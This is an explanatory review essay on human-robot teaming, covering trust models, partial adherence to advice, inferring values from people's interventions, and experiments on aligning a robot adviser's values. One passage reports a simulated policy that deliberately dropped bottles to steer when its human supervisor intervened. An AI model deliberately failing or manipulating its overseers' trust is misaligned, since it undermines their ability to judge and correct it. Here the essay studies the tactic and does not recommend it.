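Their main example has five states, which can be pictured as stages in treating a patient. At the start, a doctor chooses between a new treatment and the usual one. The usual treatment leads to a lasting good outcome, worth 1 in every later period. The new treatment brings an immediate extra benefit of 0.1 and can lead to the same good outcome, but only with the right follow-up. The doctor's habitual follow-up to the new treatment leads to a lasting bad outcome, worth −1 in every later period. This habit normally does no harm because she never starts the new treatment.

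With a discount factor of 0.5, the usual policy earns 0.5. The ideal policy, which starts the new treatment and follows it up correctly, earns 0.55. Now suppose the algorithm recommends the ideal policy to a doctor with adherence level $\theta$. She starts the new treatment with probability $\theta$, which is worth an extra 0.05. She then gets the follow-up wrong with probability $1-\theta$, which turns +0.5 into −0.5. The expected return is

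$$0.5 + 0.05\,\theta - \theta(1-\theta) = 0.5 + \theta(\theta - 0.95).$$

At an adherence level of 0.475, this is about 0.27, roughly half of what she would earn with no advice. At 90% adherence, she still earns only 0.455. The ideal policy beats her usual one only if she follows more than 95% of the advice, and below that level the best advice is to keep to her usual policy.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, recommending the ideal policy can do worse than the usual policy by any amount, however large, in some problems. The proof uses the same five states with a discount factor close to 1. For a doctor who follows 90% of the advice, the loss is about 18 at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 180 at 0.999. The usual policy's return grows just as fast, so the loss stays close to 18% of it. That share would also increase if the bad outcome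 were worse, which the mathematics allows.

Partial adherence can also help, but only if the algorithm's policy is not already the best possible. In a variant of the example, the doctor's habitual follow-up works better than the one the algorithm recommends. The usual policy still earns 0.5 and the recommended one 0.55, but a doctor who follows the advice about half the time earns 0.78. The algorithm leads her to use the new treatment, and she often follows it up better than the algorithm would have.

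### Planning for imperfect adherence

To account for the chance that the human ignores the advice, the designer replaces the rewards and transition probabilities of each recommended action with a weighted average. The recommended action gets weight $\theta$, the probability that the human follows the advice, and the human's usual behaviour gets weight $1-\theta$. Standard methods such as value iteration then find the best advice. Advice computed this way never does worse than the human's usual policy, and its expected return never falls as adherence rises.

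The designer has to know how often the human ignores the advice and what she does instead. In a simulated treatment problem, the ideal policy gives a low dose to patients in the two healthiest states and a high dose to the rest. Recommending this policy without accounting for how often the human would follow it reduced the return by up to 6.5% if she otherwise always gave a low dose, by at most 1% if she always gave a medium dose, and by almost nothing if she always gave a high dose. In a problem about when to repair a machine, the loss reached 13% when the human's usual policy was never to repair it.

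The designer rarely knows $\theta$ exactly. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that if $\theta$ lies in a known range, planning for the lowest value gives the best guarantee, so the designer needs only a reliable lower bound. That bound may have to be very low, however. They cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode 71% of an algorithm's recommendations.

Trust may make adherence, $\theta$, rise or fall over time, and they leave this case open. They expect that letting adherence respond to the advice would make complex problems with many stages too hard to solve. Bhat and colleagues can model that response because their problem is small, with only two possible recommendations and only trust linking the sites.

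### When an adviser can ignore acceptance

An adviser doesn't always have to model how people respond to its recommendations, although Bhat and colleagues argue that it does. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that if the human's choices don't affect later states and her adherence is fixed, the best advice is the same at every adherence level. The same is true at a single site under the disuse rule, because recommending an action raises its probability by $t$. Whatever the value of $t$, the robot can't do better than recommend the action it ranks highest, though the advice helps less when trust is low.

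Whether the human accepts the advice matters once either condition fails. In the treatment example, one choice affects the next, and in the search mission, the robot's advice affects how much the human trusts it later. A real time limit would also link the sites, because if Ruth ordered a deployment against the robot's advice, she would have fewer minutes left for the other sites.

The best recommendation also depends on how likely the human is to accept each option. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that a doctor may be more willing to follow advice that is close to what she already does. Suppose that, compared with the usual low dose, a high dose is worth 10 units more to a patient and a medium dose 8 units more. If the doctor accepts the high dose half the time and the medium dose nine times in ten, recommending the high dose gains 5 units on average and the medium dose 7.2. The adviser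 should therefore recommend the medium dose, even for a single patient and even though the high dose is better.

### Supervised robots need trust models too

Flip-Team has already shown that a supervised robot benefits from predicting when the human will step in, and some models of supervision base that prediction on trust. In Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a robot arm clears three plastic bottles, a fish can and a wine glass from a table. As it reaches for each object, the human can let it continue or step in and move the object herself. The robot can't observe her trust directly, so it estimates it from what she does and plans accordingly. (The technical name for such a model is a trust-POMDP, since trust is the hidden part of a partially observable Markov decision process.)

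A robot that ignored trust reached for the glass first, because moving it successfully earned the most. The trust-aware robot started with the bottles, which nobody would mind it dropping, and left the glass until last. In an online experiment with 201 people, participants working with the trust-aware robot intervened 31% less often on the glass and 54% less often on the can. With a real arm and 20 people, the reductions were 71% for the glass and 100% for the can. The trust-aware teams scored higher in both experiments. The arm never failed in either one, so every intervention was unnecessary.

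Chen and colleagues' model of the human responds more to the stakes than the disuse rule does. In the model, the human's trust affects how likely she thinks the robot is to succeed, and she chooses by comparing expected rewards, with some noise. Letting the robot move a glass earns 3 if it succeeds and −9 if it fails, while letting it move a bottle earns 1 or 0. Stepping in always earns 0. If her estimate of the robot's chances falls from 90% to 50%, the probability that she lets it move the glass drops from 86% to 5%, but for the bottle it drops only from 71% to 62%. An adviser could use a similar rule to predict whether the human will follow a recommendation, with her weighing it against what she stands to lose. However, in Chen and colleagues' data, a model with trust fit only slightly better than one without it.

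More trust isn't always better for the team. Chen and colleagues also simulated an arm that would drop the glass nine times out of ten. A policy that maximized trust scored −1.65 on average, while one that maximized the team's reward scored −1.36. The reward-maximizing policy sometimes dropped bottles on purpose, so that the human would step in when the arm reached for the glass.

In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi and Sreedharan (2021) consider a supervisor who first decides whether to watch the robot. She and the robot have different maps, so its most efficient route can look wrong to her. It can instead take a longer route that she expects. The less she trusts the robot, the more often she watches and the sooner she stops a route that looks wrong. The robot's best policy was usually to take the expected route at the two lower levels of trust and the efficient route at the two higher levels.

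They tested this policy in a game with 79 participants, who could either watch the robot or earn extra points by labelling images. By the tenth round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with one that chose its routes at random and 0.39 with one that always took the efficient route. Teams with the trust-aware robot also had lower total costs than teams whose robot always took the expected route. They excluded people who watched in three rounds or fewer, so the results don't cover the supervisors who relied on the robot most. The method also assumes the robot's map is correct. Zahedi and Sreedharan point out that a robot that might be wrong should avoid building complete trust, because nobody would be watching when it failed.

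Whether a supervisor steps in depends on more than her trust in the robot. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), a person supervises a mobile robot arm while doing a separate target-tracking task, and the model uses both her trust in the robot and her engagement in the tracking to predict when she will interrupt. Her trust fell when she interrupted the robot but could rise when the robot asked for help.

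Trust models apply to both supervised robots and advisers, but they predict different things for each. Trust in a supervised robot affects how closely the human watches it and when she interrupts, while trust in an adviser affects which action the team takes in the first place.

At full trust, the robot's choice always goes ahead, whether the human is a supervisor who never watches or a decision maker who always accepts. At zero trust, the two arrangements have different results. Zahedi and Sreedharan's robot can still finish its task under constant supervision, as long as it takes the route the supervisor expects. In the disuse model, an adviser the human doesn't trust at all has no effect, because she acts as she would have without it.

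*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) proposes keeping trust "good enough" for the task instead of as high as possible. A team can raise trust that is too low, dampen trust that is too high, or give the human more control so that the task requires less trust. The last option can compensate for low trust in a supervised robot, but not in one that only advises, because the human already makes every choice.

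## What acceptances, rejections and interventions reveal about values

To predict how Ruth will respond to its advice, a robot has to infer both her weights and her trust in it, largely from her behaviour. A supervised robot observes her orders, corrections and silence, while a robot that advises her observes which recommendations she accepts or rejects. Each of those responses depends on both what she wants and how far she trusts the robot.

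### Stopping a robot or correcting it

Jeon and colleagues treat every reaction to a robot as a choice between things the robot could do. A person who switches a robot off chooses to have it stay where it is rather than finish its planned motion. A person who pushes its arm aside chooses one push from all those she could have made, so a correction can reveal more than a shutdown. The noisily rational formula gives the probability of each choice under any set of weights. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still models shutdowns this way.

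A person's choice of reaction is also evidence about her values. Jeon and colleagues propose that if she switches the robot off when she could have nudged it, the robot should infer that stopping suited her goals better than a nudge.

Suppose a supervised robot starts to lead the team into a 70% site unprotected, and the supervisor can let it continue or make it deploy the armoured robot. If she is watching, a supervisor with Ruth's weights intervenes 97% of the time and one with Owen's about 4%. An intervention is therefore evidence for Ruth's weights over Owen's by about 25 to 1, as strong as the evidence from an unadvised choice.

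### Silence counts only if she is watching

Silence from a supervisor who is certainly watching favours Owen's weights by about 36 to 1. But she may be looking elsewhere. Let $v$ be the probability that she is watching, and let $g$ be the probability that a watching person with given weights lets the robot continue. Then

$$P(\text{silence}) = (1-v) + v\,g, \qquad P(\text{intervention}) = v\,(1-g).$$

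| Chance that she is watching | Silence favours Owen's weights by | Intervention favours Ruth's weights by |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 to 1 | 25 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.9 to 1 | 25 to 1 |
| 10% | 1.1 to 1 | 25 to 1 |

An intervention keeps its value because only someone who is watching can intervene, so $v$ cancels out of the ratio. (This assumes that people with either set of weights watch equally often. A supervisor who worries more about injuries may well watch dangerous sites more closely.)

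Supervisors who are watching can also step in late. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) had people supervise a simulated car and take over when it drove badly. To imitate growing trust, they asked the supervisors to tolerate larger errors as the car improved. But some supervisors also delayed without being asked to, either because they reacted too slowly or because they waited to see whether the car would recover.

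They then compared ways of learning from these interventions. One method treated driving as good if no intervention followed within 30 time steps. On a simulated highway, every test run of the resulting car ended early, in a collision or off the road. With a method that copied the supervisors' driving and learned nothing from the absence of intervention, 85% of runs ended early. Zhu and colleagues' method, which asked supervisors to rate on a four-point scale how late they had stepped in, reduced this to 34%. Part of that gain came from extra practice runs without a supervisor; when these were left out, the figure was 50%. On a roundabout and at an intersection, treating the absence of intervention as approval did no worse than ignoring it, so the harm from doing so depends on the task.

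### Why people step in when they do

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to intervene directly. In their model, a person compares the action she would take with what she expects the robot to do, and subtracts the effort of taking over:

$$P(\text{intervene}) = \Phi(\text{value of her action} - \text{expected value of the robot's} - \text{effort})$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. At the 70% site, deploying the armoured robot is worth 3.6 units more to Ruth than going in. If intervening takes 1 unit of effort, she almost always does it, but if it takes 4 units, she does it only about a third of the time. She may also stay silent because she wrongly expects the robot to deploy the armoured robot without her intervening.

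Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model on ten people supervising a robot arm that put a block through a hole. It predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds. They use the model to improve the robot's policy and do not estimate reward weights. The model assumes that people know what the robot is about to do, and it does not account for people waiting for the robot to fail in a recoverable way.

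In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analysed 3,585 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm fitting shapes into coloured holes. Many participants waited until the arm had almost finished. A model that used seven features of the arm's motion predicted their interventions better than one that used only the efficiency measure from the noisily rational model. Except for corrections made latest in the arm's motion, the timing of an intervention also helped to identify the intended hole before the person had finished moving the arm. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, the group had found that people intervened sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. The timing of an intervention therefore reflects a person's impression of the robot as well as their goals.

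### What an acceptance and a rejection are worth

An adviser's evidence has the same mathematical form as a supervised robot's, with trust in place of inattention. Under the disuse rule, Ruth defers to the robot with probability $t$ and otherwise chooses for herself. Let $q_w$ be the probability that a person with health weight $w$ would choose the recommended action unaided. Bhat and colleagues start with a probability $b(w)$ for each possible weight and update it after every reply:

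$$\text{after an acceptance:}\quad b_{\text{new}}(w) \propto \big(t + (1-t)\,q_w\big)\,b(w)$$

$$\text{after a rejection:}\quad b_{\text{new}}(w) \propto (1-t)(1-q_w)\,b(w)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that the robot rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Both lines apply Bayes' rule.

Suppose the robot is considering two hypotheses about a new teammate. If she agrees with the robot, she would choose the recommended action unaided with probability 0.8. If she disagrees, she would choose it with probability 0.2. The likelihoods of her replies are as follows, with the "agrees" hypothesis first in each pair:

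| Trust | Acceptance | Ratio for "agrees" | Rejection | Ratio for "disagrees" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.98 and 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.02 and 0.08 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 and 0.44 | 1.95 | 0.14 and 0.56 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 4 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 4 |

When trust is 0.9, the robot learns almost nothing from an acceptance, because the person would probably have accepted either way. It takes about 22 acceptances to offset one rejection, compared with about two when trust is 0.3. A rejection is equally informative at every level of trust, because a person can reject only when she is deciding for herself.

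High trust therefore gives the robot little evidence about values, because acceptances become uninformative and rejections become rare. If the teammate disagrees but her trust stays at 0.9, she still accepts 92% of the recommendations. After a mission of 40 sites, the odds would typically favour the conclusion that she disagrees by only about 8 to 1. With trust at 0.3, the robot would reach the same odds in four or five sites. When a person trusts the robot more, it has more influence over what she does but takes longer to learn whether it is using that influence as she would want.

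The constant ratio of 4 comes from the disuse rule, in which the chance of deferring doesn't depend on how bad the advice looks. If people who trust a robot reject only its worst advice, their rejections should reveal more than the ratio implies.

A robot could avoid the problem by asking for her choice before giving its advice, as Kopka and colleagues did with medical cases. Each answer would then be as informative as a reply at zero trust. The extra question takes time, though, and she might stick to her first answer to be consistent.

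### Different values, low trust or private knowledge

So far we have assumed that the robot knows how much the human trusts it. If it has to estimate that trust, it can draw the wrong conclusion no matter how many replies it receives. For example, a person with trust of 0.3 who agrees with the robot and a person with trust of 0.825 who disagrees with it would both be expected to accept 86% of its recommendations at similar sites.

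If the robot assumes that trust is 0.3 when it is really 0.9, it will mistake the deference of a teammate who disagrees with it for agreement. After ten sites, its odds will typically favour the wrong hypothesis by more than 100 to 1. The opposite error, assuming 0.9 when trust is really 0.3, misleads the robot more slowly. It will take rejections by a teammate who agrees with it as signs of different values, and after ten sites its odds will be about 4 to 1 in favour of "disagrees".

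Varying the advice would separate trust from values, because under the disuse rule switching the recommendation changes the probability of an action by exactly $t$. But the robot would sometimes have to recommend the action it considers worse. For people who combine their own evidence with an AI system's, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) instead estimates trust from how they respond to several systems that overlap to different degrees with what they already know. In that model, people's choices reveal their trust only if it is a discount they apply after weighing the evidence, not if it is a belief about how capable the system is.

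The robot can misread Ruth's values when one of them knows something the other doesn't, even if it knows exactly how much she trusts it. Suppose the robot knows the chance of a threat is 70%, while Ruth thinks it is 14%. The robot recommends using the armoured robot, but she goes in without it. If the robot assumes she shares its estimate, her rejection favours Owen's weights by 36 to 1. If it uses her actual estimate, the ratio is only 1.4 to 1, because at 14% someone with Ruth's weights would usually go in too. The robot can also err in the opposite direction when Ruth has heard something inside the building that the drone missed.

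### How Bhat and colleagues limit the confusion

In Bhat and colleagues' experiments, participants reported their trust on a slider after every site, while the mission clock was paused. The robot used these reports to estimate how each person's trust changed, so it didn't have to infer trust from acceptances alone. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) also told participants that the drone only scanned the sites and that a separate "intelligent agent" gave the advice. They asked participants to rate their trust in the agent, so that a bad scan would be less likely to lower the rating of the advice.

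They also had the robot learn only the health weight, since the two weights add up to 1. They note that the method can handle more goals with more computation. However, extra weights would give the robot more ways to explain the same rejection.

Private knowledge can still distort estimates of a person's values. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons, Shi and Yang gave the robot prior information about the sites that participants lacked, but the robot's update changes only its estimate of the health weight. If the robot misjudges what a participant believes about the threat, the error goes into that estimate.

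The slider is also an imperfect remedy, because a rating of 70 does not necessarily mean that a person defers 70% of the time, and a soldier on a real mission could hardly stop to rate the robot 40 times. Without the ratings, the robot would have to predict her trust from its own successes and failures, which it judges using its estimate of her weights. An error in that estimate would distort the predicted trust, which would in turn distort how the robot interprets her next reply.

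### Why behaviour alone can never settle it

Even with better measurements of trust and knowledge, behaviour alone would not determine a person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a "planner", which includes all her biases and turns the reward function into behaviour. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour given a suitable planner, because the planner can ignore the reward function and output what the person does.

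For example, Ruth may dislike injuries and usually pick the option she considers better, or she may like injuries and usually pick the option she considers worse. In the noisy formula, the second description reverses the sign of every reward and of $\kappa$. The product $\kappa R$ stays the same, so both descriptions predict identical choices at every site. More observations can't distinguish them, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the robot knows what she would do in every situation.

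When two theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. The two descriptions of Ruth are about equally simple, because a program can turn one into the other by flipping two signs. Some of the simplest descriptions are absurd, such as one in which she wants nothing and acts as she does regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a formal proof, that a sensible account of human biases would be more complicated than these.

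They conclude that a robot needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which it cannot get from observation. The models of the search mission assume that people tend to choose higher rewards and that injuries and delays both count as losses, which rules out the possibility that Ruth enjoys being shot. The disuse rule adds an assumption about how she combines her judgement with the robot's.

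Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists face the same problem when they infer people's preferences and beliefs from their choices. Such inferences can still be useful. Rawat and Rust cite a project that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

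Some assumptions are also much safer than others. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about one another's motives, so they must share such assumptions. Hardly anyone would dispute that soldiers dislike being shot. It is much less obvious whether a soldier who follows a robot's advice agrees with it or is deferring to it, because her acceptance looks the same in both cases.

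## Experiments on matching the robot's values to the human's

Once a robot has estimated Ruth's weights, its designer must decide whether the robot should adopt them. Most value alignment researchers assume it should. Bhat and colleagues noticed that hardly anyone had checked whether this helps a human-robot team, so they tested it in computer simulations and then with people.

Matching the robot's values to the human's had plausible benefits. Earlier studies had found that teams can perform better when a machine adapts to its human partner. People may also trust a robot more if it responds to them, and may find it more morally acceptable if it shares their values.

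### What counts as better when there is no true reward

In an assistance game, the human's reward function is correct by definition, so the robot improves whenever its values move closer to the human's. In the search mission, no one's reward function is correct by definition. Suppose the robot's designer weights health and time equally because the army needs the town searched by nightfall, while Ruth puts 0.8 on health. If the robot adopts her weights, its advice gets better by her standards but worse by the designer's.

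Bhat and colleagues accept that alignment should raise the human's own reward. They doubt that her personal values are always the best ones for the team's task. Their participants knew only that they should protect the soldier and finish quickly, and set their own priorities between the two. (Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, had assigned weights to the people commanding their robot scouts.)

Bhat and colleagues measured trust, workload, how often people chose the recommended action, and a performance score that used each participant's own priorities. The experiments could not measure how close the robot came to the right answer because there was no true reward to compare against.

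### Simulated teams at low and high risk

The simulations paired humans and robots with many combinations of health weights. Threats were present at 30% of sites in one set of missions and 70% in the other. The drone's readings clustered around 10% at empty sites and 90% at sites with a gunman. The simulated humans followed the disuse rule, and their trust changed as participants' trust had in the 2022 version of the mission.

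Trust ended up lowest when a cautious human worked with a risk-taking robot, or the reverse. This mismatch damaged trust much more when threats were common. In missions with few threats, even a robot with weights very different from the human's could keep the human's trust.

The trust formula shows why. A robot with equal weights advises Ruth to go in at every site, and she counts this as a success whenever the building is empty, which is at 70% of sites in the safer town and 30% in the more dangerous one. If a success adds 10 units of experience and a failure 20, as before, her trust settles at about 0.54 in the safer town and 0.18 in the other. The figures are the same for Owen with a robot that has Ruth's weights and accurate scans, because it recommends the armoured robot only where there is a gunman, and he counts each of those recommendations as a failure.

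The simulated humans judge advice by their own weights, so a robot with different weights is bound to disappoint them sometimes. Because this result is built into the model, the simulations can't show that real people trust an aligned robot more. They do show that, if people judge advice this way, the harm from misalignment depends on how often the difference in weights matters.

Bhat and colleagues also compared a robot that kept equal weights with one that learned the human's weights and adopted them. Adapting preserved the trust of humans who put more than half of the weight on health. It made no clear difference for the others, because they wanted to go straight in and the robot with equal weights already recommended that. A robot with other fixed weights would have disappointed a different group of people.

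### Two cautious partners who lose trust

In one set of simulations, the human and the robot were both extremely cautious. Their values matched, but trust was generally very low.

Suppose Ruth and the robot both put 0.95 on health and 0.05 on time. At a site with a 10% chance of a threat, deploying the armoured robot gives a reward of −0.5, while going in without it gives −0.95 on average. The robot therefore recommends deploying, which is the better choice under Ruth's own weights. But nine times out of ten there is no threat, and going straight in would have carried no penalty. Because Ruth judges the recommendation by the outcome rather than by expected reward, she counts good advice as a failure. In a town where 30% of sites contain a threat, a robot that recommends deploying almost everywhere fails by her measure about 70% of the time. Her trust settles near 0.18, as low as it would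 with a badly misaligned robot in the more dangerous town.

Bhat and colleagues conclude that full alignment may not be best when the human is extremely cautious, and that it could reduce both trust and performance. They suggest a middle ground between full alignment and none. The example supports their conclusion about trust, but a compromise can increase the human's expected loss. If the robot recommended going in at the 10% site to keep Ruth's trust, and she followed the advice, her expected loss would nearly double.

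### Two experiments with students

Bhat and colleagues then ran two experiments at the University of Michigan, with 30 students in the first and 24 in the second. Each student completed three missions of 40 sites, and the robot used a different strategy in each:

- The non-learner treated the participant's weights as identical to its own.
- The non-adaptive learner estimated the participant's weights and used them to predict her trust and her choices, but it still picked recommendations by its own weights.
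- The adaptive learner estimated the participant's weights and also picked recommendations by them.

The order of the strategies varied between participants, and nobody told them which one the robot was using.

The two experiments differed in the robot's prior, its beliefs about a participant's weights before she made any choices. In the first, the prior came from data on earlier participants, who cared more about health than time. In the second, the prior was flat, with every health weight equally likely. Bhat and colleagues explain that the robots that did not adapt took their fixed weights from this flat prior. Its average is 0.5, so those robots weighted health and time equally.

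With the informed prior, the averages were:

| Measure | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Trust after the last site (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Trust questionnaire (0 to 100) | 74.2 | 71.1 | 68.3 |
| Agreements, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Willingness to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
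| Workload | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 |
| Performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |

Only the willingness to rely on the robot differed significantly, and it was lower for the adaptive learner than for the non-learner. Bhat and colleagues suggest that even small adjustments may have made the adaptive learner seem less predictable. Chance is another possible explanation. With seven independent measures and the usual 5% threshold, at least one would appear significant about 30% of the time even if the strategies had identical effects. (These measures overlap, so the figure is only a rough guide.)

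With the flat prior, the results were very different:

| Measure | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last site (0 to 1) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Trust questionnaire (0 to 100) | 34.5 | 35.0 | 60.6 |
| Agreements, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Willingness to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
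| Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The differences between strategies were significant on every measure except performance. Participants also felt less frustrated with the adaptive learner and thought they had performed better with it.

The second experiment also appears as the human study in Bhat and colleagues' book chapter, with the same 24 participants and the same results. An earlier report covers 12 students, who were probably among the 24 because data collection was still under way. The evidence for adaptation with a flat prior therefore comes from one small experiment.

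### A good guess about the group

Bhat and colleagues conclude that matching the robot's values to the individual person's helps only when the robot lacks a good prior. They say this extends Milli and colleagues' work on when robots should obey, although the robots in Bhat and colleagues' work only gave advice.

With the flat prior, the adaptive learner reached about as many agreements as the robots that started with the informed prior, but people trusted it less on average (0.65 compared with 0.71 to 0.73). The comparison is rough because the two groups contained different people. But it suggests that a good estimate of what people in a group typically want can raise trust as much as learning each person's weights during the mission.

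The estimate was good partly because the earlier participants came from the same population. Bhat and colleagues expect personal learning to matter more among people who differ more. They also note that most people in this task favour health, so one estimate fits nearly everyone. This shared preference also makes a robot with equal weights a weak comparison. If the experiment used the same costs as the simulations, the robots that did not adapt would have favoured going straight in even where a gunman was very likely.

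In the second experiment, the robot gained almost nothing by learning a person's values without adopting them. Average trust in this non-adaptive learner was 0.45, compared with 0.42 for the non-learner, and participants agreed with the two robots at about the same number of sites.

These results complicate the argument that an adviser needs a model of when people will follow its advice. All three robots had such a model, so the experiments could not show whether having one helps. They did show that putting learned weights into the model made little difference while the robot kept its own goals, whereas people's trust rose when the recommendations themselves changed.

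### Shared values or just agreement

Participants could compare the robot's recommendations with what they wanted to do, but they never saw its weights. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the greater number of agreements lowered workload and raised trust. If so, a robot that simply predicted each person's choice and recommended it could have earned the same trust without representing anyone's values.

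Agreement can raise trust in tasks where values play no part. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked 301 people to predict whether participants in speed dating would want to see their dates again. In the first 20 cases, which most people felt confident about, a computer model made the same prediction as the majority 40%, 70% or 100% of the time. Its accuracy was 70% in all three conditions. When the model had agreed with the majority more often, people thought it was more accurate, trusted it more, and followed it more often in ten later cases, even when it was wrong.

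In a second experiment, Lu and Yin had 466 people work through 20 cases and then told them the model's overall accuracy. From then on, people's reliance on the model depended mostly on that figure and no longer on how often the model had agreed with them.

Bhat and colleagues' participants found out after every site whether a gunman had been inside. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, tested the effect of agreement with and without that kind of feedback. Their 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be arrested again, and the algorithm agreed with them on one, five or nine of ten difficult cases. Agreement had little effect on how much people relied on the algorithm later. The few increases in reliance appeared only among people who never learned the outcomes.

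*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) found that similarity still mattered when people saw the correct answers during a practice phase, so the results above may not rule out agreement alone as the explanation for the large effect in the search mission. Its experiments, with 901 participants in total, compared equally accurate decision aids that erred either on questions most people find hard or on questions most people find easy. People judged the aids with humanlike mistakes to be more useful, accurate and predictable, and were more likely to take their advice when it contradicted their own first answer.

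The results may differ because Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement only on difficult cases, where people may not hold a disagreement against the algorithm. The dissimilar aids in the other study failed on easy questions, so their mistakes may have looked absurd. A recommendation to enter a building with a 90% chance of a gunman could look just as absurd to a student who cares mainly about health.

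That student can't tell whether the robot has different priorities or is bad at judging danger, because the advice is the same in both cases. The adaptive learner may therefore have gained trust by seeming more competent. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by using a robot that shares a participant's weights but often disagrees with her because it has better information. If she came to trust it after learning the outcomes, frequent agreement could not be the reason.

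### A score based on the participants' own priorities

Before each mission, participants moved a slider to show how they weighed health against time. The performance score applied those weights to what was left at the end:

$$\text{performance} = w_{\text{health}} \times \text{\% of health left} + w_{\text{time}} \times \text{\% of time left}$$

Suppose Ruth and Owen each finish with 60% of their health and 20% of their time. Ruth scores 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20, or 52, while Owen scores 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 20, or 36, for the same result. This scoring makes sense if each person's own priorities define success, but it doesn't measure whether those priorities were good for the team. A commander who needed the town searched quickly might rank the missions differently.

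The score may also be unfair to the adaptive learner, which adopted the weights it inferred from people's choices rather than the ones they set on the slider. Where the two differed, the score measured the robot against goals it was not pursuing.

With the flat prior, performance rose from 45.9 with the non-learner to 51.6 with the adaptive learner. Scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 14 to 19 points, so an experiment with 24 people could easily miss a real improvement of this size. Bhat and colleagues write that alignment maintained the same objective performance, but the lack of a significant difference does not establish that. *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives*, a March 2024 press release from the University of Michigan, overstated the result by reporting that team performance had improved, when only the participants' own impression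 of their performance improved significantly.

### Advice that people could do without

Bhat and colleagues attribute the similar performance to the screen, which they had redesigned after feedback from the 2022 participants so that people could decide by themselves. It showed the chance of a threat and the expected search time with and without the armoured robot, which was usually enough information to make the choice. People therefore chose much the same way whichever robot advised them, and only the adaptive learner learned to match their choices.

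On this account, the 35.6 agreements mostly reflect how well the robot predicted people rather than how much they relied on it. The trust ratings would then have been only weakly related to behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the disuse rule, which the robots used to predict their participants. Under this rule, switching the recommendation should change the probability of an action by 42 percentage points at a trust level of 0.42, and by 65 points at 0.65. If people's choices hardly depended on which robot was advising them, the rule greatly overestimated the influence of advice in this task.

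The mission is therefore a weak test of how alignment affects decision support. An adviser is most useful when it has important information that the human can't easily get. The robot had some prior information about the sites that participants lacked, but the drone's reading gave participants most of what they needed. Alignment might affect performance much more where people depend on the advice.

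Bhat and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot had to balance only two goals and choose between two recommendations. If more actions were available, the robot could not label its advice a success or failure by comparing it with a single alternative. Their method also assumes that a person's weights stay the same throughout a mission, although someone with little time left may start to take more risks. Bhat told the university that he wanted to remove this assumption next.

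### Later experiments on advisers with values

In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) used two talking robot heads to follow up the work on value alignment and trust. Seventeen people chose which of two words better described a set of images related to human values. They then heard both robots' answers and could change their own. In a separate task, the robots described pictures. One linked the pictures to human experience, remarking, for example, how wonderful it is to have someone to take care of you, while the other commented on things like the colours.

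Most participants could tell which robot was meant to be aware of values, and they rated it as more loyal. But when it alone disagreed with them, they changed their answer in 2.8% of trials, which was not significantly more than the 1.0% for the other robot. They changed their answer far more often when both robots disagreed with them, in 22.7% of trials.

The experiment was small, and the robot talked about values in general rather than learning or adopting the participant's own, so the experiment did not test alignment. Talking about values this way can apparently make a robot seem more loyal without making it more persuasive.

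*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* comes closer to separating shared values from agreement. The study measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. One is whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. An adviser can share the values of someone who puts family first and still recommend the promotion, because the money will help her care for the children. Another can recommend keeping the time for a reason she cares less about, such as staying free for a bigger job offer later.

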